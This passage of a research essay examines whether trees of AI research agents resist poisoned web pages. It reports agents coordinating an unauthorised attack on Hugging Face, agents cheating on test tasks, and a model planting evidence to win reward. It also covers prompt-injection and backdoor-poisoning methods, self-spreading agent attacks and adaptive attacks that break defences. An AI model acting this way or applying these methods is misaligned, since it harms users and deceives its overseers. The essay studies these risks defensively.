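Research agents have to find the evidence themselves. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when one of the pages they can find directly states a false answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No accurate document states the answer, but the agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records, or from a separate set of accounts and gate records. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong supplier. The review contains no attack input, so if the agent believes it, the agent has been misled but is still trying to help.

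A single planted page had a large effect:

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

In most of the new errors, the agents gave the planted answer. They could have kept searching, since they were allowed up to 100 steps. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every task, but after the researchers added the false page, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. The number of tasks in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. In two of the runs that the researchers examined closely, however, the agent repeated the false answer after reading records that refuted it.

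*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent must complete m steps to refute a false claim, and before each step it stops with probability s and accepts the claim. It then accepts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m.

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps, it has a 67% chance of stopping before it finishes. The researchers didn't estimate the chance of stopping for real agents, but the formula shows why a claim that takes many steps to refute helps an adversary, even if each step is easy. Giving the agent a larger budget doesn't help if it stops before using it.

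To separate searching from reasoning, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the relevant records and the false page in one prompt. It answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, compared with 12 in a baseline run where it had to search. GPT-5.4 could therefore weigh the evidence well on its own once the evidence had been collected. This weakens the case for splitting up the reasoning, at least when all the evidence fits in one prompt and the records are reliable.

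Splitting up the search might still help. A tree could assign one leaf to the certificates and another to the delivery dates, and neither could complete its task by copying a supplier's name from the trade review. But if the top node passed the whole question to one leaf, that leaf might return the planted answer without mentioning the conflicting records. The experiment didn't compare these arrangements, though it tested a second research system, MiroFlow, whose accuracy with GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

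Instructions can also make an agent search longer. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers. Two instructions that were more specific, telling it to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing what kind of false page they had planted, so an adversary who disguised a false page as a record might do better against them. Any test of a tree should give the single reader equally good instructions, because otherwise the effect of better instructions may be mistaken for the effect of splitting.

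Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found the same weakness in agents that write long reports. They generated 5,933 misleading documents and tested two open research systems, each with three language models, as well as Gemini Deep Research. They counted a failure only when the finished report endorsed the false conclusion. Agents sometimes failed in this way, and defences applied before or after the research reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. Yet models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when asked to check them. The agents had difficulty applying that judgement during a long investigation, so if a tree with separate checking nodes has an advantage anywhere, it should be there.

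### Rating the publisher

The experiments provide much less evidence about judging publishers. *DRNOISE* presented the same false claims as trade reviews, official audit reports and anonymous forum posts. GPT-5.4 answered 12 tasks correctly with either the trade review or the audit report, and 35 with the forum post. It gave the forum post less weight, but still adopted its answer in more than half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The forum post's claim was also worded more cautiously, so the publisher may not explain the whole difference. The audit report reduced accuracy no more than the trade review did, which suggests that the seller of Y wouldn't need to imitate a regulator and that an ordinary trade site might be enough.

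Asking a model which source it finds convincing may not reveal which one it will follow. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a controversial question with one paragraph arguing for "yes" and another for "no". The researchers recorded which paragraph the answer followed, then repeated each test with the order reversed. They also asked the models separately whether each paragraph was persuasive. The two measures were only weakly correlated, so a node may rate the seller's page as unconvincing and still follow it when answering. The study doesn't show which of the two judgements is more accurate, because it measured how the paragraphs influenced the models and not whether they were true.

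*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that language models' confidence didn't properly reflect unreliable evidence. If newer models have the same problem, sending a warning about the seller up the tree won't fix it, because the parent will give the warning too little weight. Designers could instead have ordinary software combine the ratings, as truth-discovery algorithms do, but the ratings would still need to be good.

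None of these experiments tests whether trees can answer the questions that make them attractive for checking sources, such as who owns a site, whether a register lists its trial, and whether pages that agree share an author. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers handled such questions well, but better results from checking single facts would not show that a tree can handle them too.

### A fair comparison

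A direct test would give a tree and a single reader the same model, search tool and total computation. Both would search the same collection of honest and planted pages, and the researchers would score only their final answers. Equal computation is essential because trees usually read more, which leaves the gains of both Anthropic's research agents and MADAM-RAG open to doubt. The single reader should be free to use its computation for longer searches, second attempts and checks of its own work.

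The questions should be about invented companies or medicines, so that neither system can answer from memory. Each planted page should have a publisher whose ownership and past claims the systems can look up. In some questions the planted pages should outnumber the honest ones, and in others a single honest page should give the right warning, so that counting pages isn't enough. Researchers would record false answers separately from refusals to answer, because a tree that often declines to answer might look safer without judging sources any better. They would need about 400 questions for each system to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, or fewer if both systems answered the same questions.

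Three versions of the test would show where any advantage comes from. In the first, both systems would receive all the relevant pages, including the planted ones, to test how well they check claims. In the second, they would have to search, but would receive an accurate rating of every publisher. In the third, they would have to search and rate the publishers themselves. If the tree did better only when it had to search, designers might get the same benefit by giving a single reader a checklist of records to find. If its lead grew when it also had to rate the publishers, that would be direct evidence that splitting up the question of trust improves the answer.

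## Whether one poisoned page spreads through the tree and into the trained model

Even if a tree judges sources better than a single reader does, it also reads many more of them, so it has more chances to encounter a poisoned one. The second disputed point is whether the damage stops at the node that read the page or spreads to the tree's answer and then to the model trained on that answer.

### How often a tree meets a poisoned page

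Suppose that adversaries planted or altered 0.1% of the pages a tree might read, and that the tree draws n pages independently. The chance that it reads at least one poisoned page is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If one page in 1,000 is poisoned, independently of the others, a tree that reads ten pages has a 1% chance of reading at least one poisoned page. The chance rises to about 10% for 100 pages and 63% for 1,000. At that rate, a tree that answers thousands of questions will routinely read poisoned pages, so its safety can't depend on avoiding them.

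Adversaries plant pages where they expect to gain something, so the pages a real search returns aren't independent draws. If 0.1% of pages are poisoned, four pages chosen at random would include a poisoned one only 0.4% of the time, but one of the four pages on drugs X and Y comes from the seller of Y. The calculation therefore understates the danger for questions that somebody wants to influence and overstates it for the rest.

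### Voters who make the same mistakes

If three voters each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two err in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single voter.

Most groups of voters fall somewhere between these cases. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, uses a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

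N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes and a hundred count as 3.3. More attempts can never raise the number of independent votes above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. The researchers hoped that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy would make the errors less alike, but it didn't solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In that model, shared errors set a minimum error rate that a larger committee can't reduce.

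Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors correlate, especially among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

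Nobody was trying to mislead the models in these tests. A planted page gives every voter that reads it the same false evidence, so their errors are likely to be even more alike. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind answers instead of only counting them. That can expose a bad inference, but the seller's claim is false because it describes an invented trial, not because it contains a bad inference.

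### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and MAKER completed it without a mistake. For each move, it made separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

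For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one call in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing every move correctly, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

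These figures assume independent errors. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, and no move was wrong in both runs. At one error per thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, so a strong tendency to repeat the same errors would probably have shown up. But on the full puzzle, the first two answers were both wrong more often than expected by chance, mainly when the researchers accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers reduced the problem. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers describe correlated errors as an open problem in machine learning.

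MAKER is good evidence for reliability amplification, but it doesn't test security, because every call received a correct strategy and none read anything written by a stranger. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory and compares it to MAKER's design, but the theory excludes general debate between language models because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

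If a page misleads nine readers in ten, MAKER's voting makes the error more likely, as a simple majority vote would. When an answer must lead by three votes to win, the false answer wins 729 times out of 730.

### Honest agents who read a false passage

A false claim can also spread through conversation, even if every agent is trying to help. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) set up debates between three copies of the same model. They gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three of the copies, without warning them that it might be false. They compared each debate with a vote among three copies that had the same passages but didn't talk to one another. The test covered three models and questions about common sense, facts and morals.

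When one of the three copies had read the false passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than the silent vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The groups mostly resisted the falsehood because the other two copies outvoted the misled one, not because they persuaded it. Debate helped more when most copies were misled, raising accuracy by up to 24 points over the silent vote. But when all three had read the passage, their accuracy was 14 to 47 points lower than in debates where none had.

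The misled copy was no more persuasive than any other copy that disagreed with the group. Speaking order mattered much more. Copies that disagreed with it switched to its answer 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% when it spoke first. A node that reads its leaves' answers in sequence might show a similar bias, which designers could test for by changing the order.

On the common-sense task, giving one copy a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one copy a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the harm. True passages therefore spread better than false ones, although the difference was smaller on factual questions and one model showed no difference on those. When only one source is right, such as the regulator's warning about X and Y, a leaf that reads it might therefore influence the answer more than a simple vote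 would allow.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, and didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. A separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the copies had already stated their answers. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so a typical false page would have a smaller effect. Becker and colleagues also didn't test groups that mixed different models.

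### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

Attack inputs can spread further than false claims if a compromised agent passes them on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which a harmful input spread through populations of up to a million agents as they chatted in pairs. In another 2024 experiment, Prompt Infection, Lee and Tiwari found that text could spread in the same way, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

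More recent results vary with the system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that, in a team of six agents, attacks carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks designed to cascade through the whole team succeeded 28%. Defences against spread can also make agents worse at working together, according to *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which is cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

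*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how depth, rewording and choice of model affect spread. The researchers gave one agent an idea or a task and a drive to spread it, then measured whether other agents adopted it and passed it on. They had already searched for versions that spread well, so the results describe strong attacks rather than typical ones.

In one experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. They infected their next partner 55% of the time if they had saved the text in the file containing their standing instructions, but only 17% of the time if they had saved it in an ordinary file. When agents with the text in an ordinary file didn't infect their partner, it was usually because they never brought it up. Nodes that start afresh for each question and can't edit their own instructions should therefore be safer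 than these agents.

Depth limited the spread of an ideology in an experiment with a team of six coding agents. When the corrupted agent could reach the others only through one intermediary, the ideology seldom spread past that intermediary. Rewording helped less. Agents that retold the ideology in their own words often made it milder, but they still passed on what was left. The content survived much better when they copied the text exactly. A summary can therefore weaken an attacker's control over what reaches the top of a tree, but it does not ensure that the result is harmless.

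An ideology of AI supremacy spread among coding agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models weren't always resistant, however. In the version of the pairs experiment that used harmful or unwanted tasks instead of ideologies, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected ideas to be passed on less faithfully in a more varied population. A resistant model at the upper nodes might stop an attack that had already taken over a weaker leaf, but this needs testing.

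The strongest defence was a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves. It made agents almost completely immune, and a further search for versions that could overcome it failed. Some warned agents even persuaded their corrupted partners to delete the text. But the warning worked against a recognisable pattern, which an attack on the drug question doesn't need to follow. If the attack makes just one leaf report that X and Y are safe, honest nodes may pass the report up as an ordinary finding.

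### When depth contains the damage

More levels give a tree more chances to stop a bad answer, but they also give it more leaves that can meet a poisoned page. Suppose each node has b children, each leaf has a small chance q of giving a poisoned answer, and a parent accepts a poisoned answer from any one child with probability r. With d levels above the leaves, the chance of a poisoned answer at the top is roughly

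q(br)ᵈ,

as long as the result is small. If br is less than 1, adding levels makes the tree safer. If br is more than 1, adding levels makes it more dangerous. For nodes with three children, the dividing line is an acceptance rate of one in three.

The table shows the chance of a poisoned final answer when q is 0.1%. The 17% and 55% rates come from the experiment in pairs and are only examples, because a parent reading a leaf's answer is in a different position.

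| Chance that a parent accepts a poisoned answer | 27 leaves, three levels below the top | 2,187 leaves, seven levels below the top |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.013% | 0.0009% |
| 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 0.45% | 3.2% |

Nodes with five children would need an acceptance rate below 20%, so parents must be more careful when a question is split into more parts. A parent that requires two independent sources before accepting a claim should do much better than the formula suggests. However, the formula assumes that leaves encounter poisoned pages independently. If one planted page ranks first for many related searches, it can mislead a large share of the leaves at once, and even a careful parent can then accept its claim.

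The calculation also assumes that damage travels only upwards, but a corrupted parent might write harmful follow-up questions to its other children. Designers could prevent this by making every node send all its questions before it reads any answers, though the node could not then follow up on what it learned. Separating instructions from outside text, as multi-CaMeL does, is less restrictive.

Tools can let nodes communicate in ways the designers never planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board in July 2026, and 700 of them joined the attack.

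### When a poisoned answer becomes a training label

Suppose the tree accepts the seller's claim and answers that X and Y are safe together. Before distillation, somebody could open the tree and see that the answer relied on the seller's site. Distillation trains the model to give the same answer without the subquestions behind it, so the answer no longer comes with the evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

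The next tree uses copies of this model as its nodes. A node that gets a question about X and Y may answer from memory instead of searching, and three copies will probably agree because they all learned the same falsehood. If the seller later takes the page down, the copies will still repeat its claim. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar process among agents that save and reuse skills. An agent imitates a malicious skill when it writes a new one, and the new skill then becomes a template for others, so deleting the original doesn't remove the skills derived from it.

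Whether such errors build up depends on how quickly later trees correct them. Let e be the share of the model's answers that poisoning has made wrong. Suppose each round of training adds new errors to a share a of answers and corrects a share c of the old ones. Then, while e is small,

e_next = (1 − c)e + a,

and the share of wrong answers settles at a/c. If each round poisons another 0.1% of answers and corrects 20% of the inherited errors, the share settles at 0.5%. If no round corrects anything, it rises by 0.1 percentage points every time.

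A wrong answer can also cause others, because many larger questions may depend on the same subquestion. If each surviving error produces g more on average, the inherited part becomes (1 − c)(1 + g)e. With 20% corrected in each round, inherited errors grow from round to round once g exceeds 0.25. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary by subject. A wrong claim about a common enzyme might affect hundreds of answers about drugs, while one about an unusual drug combination might affect only a few.

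Designers could keep a separate record of the sources behind every training answer. If a page turned out to be poisoned, they could remove all the answers that relied on it and retrain from an earlier version of the model. They could also avoid teaching the model such facts. The training answer to the drug question could be to consult the current drug register, much as Christiano hoped to keep outside facts apart from the reasoning the model learns. The model would then need a lookup each time. It would also still learn from the tree which sources to trust, so an adversary could try to manipulate that choice instead.

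### How few documents can implant a behaviour

Poisoned training data can also teach a model a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

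In every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training text.

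Distillation is more like fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example questions and answers. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, by teaching models to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw.

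If the same holds for distillation, a small, constant rate of poisoning becomes more dangerous as designers collect more answers. At a rate of 0.1%, a set of 100,000 answers contains 100 poisoned ones, and a set of a million contains 1,000. The poisoned answers would produce a hidden behaviour only if they all taught the same thing. Unrelated falsehoods would instead teach the model many separate mistakes.

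The tree also makes the adversary's task harder. In the experiments, the adversary wrote the training examples directly, whereas text on a web page has to get through the tree before it can influence a training answer. If the tree blocked 99 of every 100 attempts, getting 250 poisoned examples into the training set would take about 25,000 attempts. Nobody knows how many examples it would take to train a behaviour into the model after the tree had reworded them.

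Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the hidden behaviours, at a rate that depended on how the model had learned it. The researchers didn't test whether such behaviours survive the full safety training that commercial models receive. But many models learn from public web text during training, so an adversary may be able to poison every copy of a model in a tree before the tree starts reading web pages.

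### Frozen snapshots and live search

A frozen snapshot of the web makes poisoning much easier to trace and undo, because investigators can repeat a lookup and get the same text the leaf received. When they find a poisoned page, they can search the records for every answer that used it. With live search, the page may have changed by then, or the site may have shown different text to different visitors.

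A page may already be poisoned when it is frozen. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that goes into training data. If 6.5% of the pages in a snapshot were poisoned, a tree that read ten at random would read at least one of them about 49% of the time.

Designers can reduce the risk by waiting before they use a snapshot, so that others have time to notice falsehoods. If readers or site owners exposed half of the remaining planted pages each month, and designers removed those pages, an eighth would be left after three months. But the tree would also miss every new warning from the regulator during that time. The delay also works poorly against a page like the seller's if few people read it closely enough to complain.

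These tradeoffs suggest using snapshots for training and live search for urgent questions. If a live search misleads the tree, the harm may stop with that answer, as long as designers don't train on it. Designers could check the new pages and then add them to a later snapshot. A mistake in the training data is harder to contain because it can affect every later tree.

Live access also makes it harder to tell what a model has learned. An agent taking a test may find the published answers online, and a model trained on its successful attempts may then learn to look for answer keys instead of solving problems. Greenblatt reports that in the July incident, agents found a way to cheat on every task in their test within four hours. Testing on a snapshot that excludes the answers avoids the simplest version of this problem, as long as the agents can't reach anything else.

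### A model that writes what its overseers read

The danger changes if the model in training can publish text that its overseers may later find. This can cause trouble even if nobody intends harm. A user might post one of the model's wrong answers on a forum, and a later tree might count the post as independent support for that answer. Each new copy of the mistake could make the tree more confident in it.

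Training can make the problem worse. It rewards the model for answers that the overseers accept, and a model with write access can earn that reward either by improving its answer or by changing the evidence they check it against. If planting evidence sometimes leads to higher rewards, training may strengthen that behaviour even if the designers never notice it. The model is then doing what the seller of Y does, but it may know much more about how the tree judges pages.

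Public posts may be a weak channel for attacks that have to copy themselves. When Papadopoulos and colleagues made agents communicate through a copy of a social network, the same search methods failed to produce text that spread successfully. The agents distrusted the posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts at such attacks but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. But it is easier to attack a tree with a false page about a drug, because only the nodes that search for that drug have to believe it.

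The simplest protection is to train on a snapshot of the web taken before any model in the series had a means of publishing. The models can't have influenced those pages, though other adversaries may have. To use later pages safely, designers would need a record of everything the models published and a way to recognise copies of it. Denying the models write access during training is easier, but users can still publish the models' answers afterwards.

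### Following a planted page from leaf to model

Researchers would have to follow known poisoned pages through the whole process to settle how far poisoning spreads. They could build a fixed collection of pages about invented drugs, run identical trees with and without the poisoned pages, and record where the answers begin to differ. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses suitable measurements for a chain of four agents, including how far contamination travels and how often it reaches the final output. A test of amplification would also need to vary the number of children per node, the depth of the tree, the length of the answers and the mix of models.

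The researchers would next distil each tree's answers into a model, delete the planted pages, and ask the model the original questions and related ones. They would then use copies of that model as nodes in another tree and repeat the process for several rounds. Some trees should have access to accurate sources that contradict the planted claim, so that they have a chance to correct it.

The most important result would be whether the number of errors traceable to the planted pages rises or falls from one round to the next. If it falls each round, even against adversaries who know the design, amplification can recover from an occasional poisoned page. If it rises after the pages are gone, the tree itself is spreading the damage, and better filtering of new pages won't be enough to stop it.

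## Whether attacks become harder faster than attackers improve

How much damage poisoned pages do depends partly on how hard it is to write one that works. Christiano hoped that each round of security amplification would multiply that work until nobody could afford it. But attackers improve as well. Suppose each round multiplies the cost of an attack by m, while better tools cut an attacker's costs by a factor of g each year. To stay level, the tree needs

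log g / log m

extra rounds every year. If each round doubles the cost and attackers become ten times as efficient in a year, the tree needs 3.3 extra rounds. If each round adds only 10% to the cost, it needs 24.

These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured m for an amplification tree. Researchers have mostly measured how often attacks succeed against single models and simple agents.

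### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

A defence can look strong if its developers test it only on attacks that already exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could see how a defended system responded and revise their attempts. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For most of the twelve, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

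| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
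| A separate model that filters text | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, the benchmark that most tests of CaMeL use. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. In the earlier *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

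Human attackers did even better than software. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The prize money averaged $500 per challenge, not counting the participants' unpaid time.

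The researchers gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The contest offers some evidence on difficulty, because it ran the same tasks with and without a defence and recorded the share of submissions that succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, adding MELON cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4%, making success about 28 times rarer. With GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, MELON only halved the share, from 2.3% to 1.1%. At low effort, the share rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

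PromptGuard's results were stranger. On five of six models, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it. This probably happened because different people attacked the two versions, or because the attackers had learned from earlier attempts, rather than because the filter helped them. The contest therefore can't provide a reliable value for m, but it does show that a defence's effect can vary greatly between models.

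None of the twelve defences splits text among many readers or isolates readers as CaMeL does, so the study doesn't refute either approach. But it is a good reason to doubt any low attack success rate measured only with known attacks.

### Rates that developers published in 2026

Developers report some of their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In a comparison of four developers in spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers several settings. These are the results with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards:

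| Setting | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tool use, coding and computer use | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |

The mixed test uses 1,130 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected in a public competition. The attacks are fixed, so an attacker given 15 attempts tries 15 of them without learning from each failure. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. In the computer test, it practised directly on the test cases. Anthropic considers its adaptive tests easier for attackers than real conditions, where they usually don't know exactly which system they face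 and risk detection with every attempt.

Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, its predecessor from May. The attack success rate per attempt fell roughly tenfold in two months, from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. More capable models aren't always safer, though. Browsing attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5.

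Extra safeguards reduced the rates further. Software that inspects what the model is about to read cut the success rate in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%. In browsing, Anthropic combined this with a second system that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The result, covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, came seven months after OpenAI admitted that the problem might never be fully solved. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Blocking dangerous actions also wouldn't stop a leaf from wrongly reporting that drugs X and Y are safe together.

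In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That test used 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, including newer ones. Anthropic had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% on the set of 1,130, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate in OpenAI's test may mean that the newer attacks are stronger, though the mix of scenarios may also have changed.

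On OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which makes failures about 18 times rarer. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

These differences matter for trees because designers often use less capable models for the leaves, as Anthropic did in its research system. In Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, its less capable variants. The attack success rate a developer reports for its best model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the nodes that read the web.

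### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker with a low success rate per attempt can still have a good chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a tree, those attempts could happen when 100 leaves each read a different hostile page.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan test. The others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

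| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11 they worked about 43% of the time. In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

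This helps a leaf in one of the safe situations, since an attacker who keeps trying there may never succeed. But an attacker who can choose the situation will look for a weak one, where the danger is much greater than the average suggests. The danger also depends on the kind of task, which the average doesn't show. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attacks through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

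### Attackers built from better models

Better models help both attackers and defenders. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that OpenAI trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and a defender earned one when it resisted and still finished its task. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5.

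OpenAI then used these attacks to train newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the hostile instructions come from the user, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability. This fits what Nasr and colleagues observed about earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed list of attacks gave little protection but training against attacks that kept improving gave some.

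The protection didn't carry over fully to other attackers. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Part of the gap comes from the kind of attack, since Gray Swan's attacks arrive through outside content, as they would for a tree that reads the web.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type, and keeps it private. Few outsiders could afford to do the same in 2026, but the cost of a given level of ability tends to fall. Practising on a copy of the target can also be enough. GPT-Red trained on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one, including cancelling another customer's order. An adversary who could build a copy of an amplification tree could practise in the same way before publishing a malicious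 web page.

### What it costs to plant a claim

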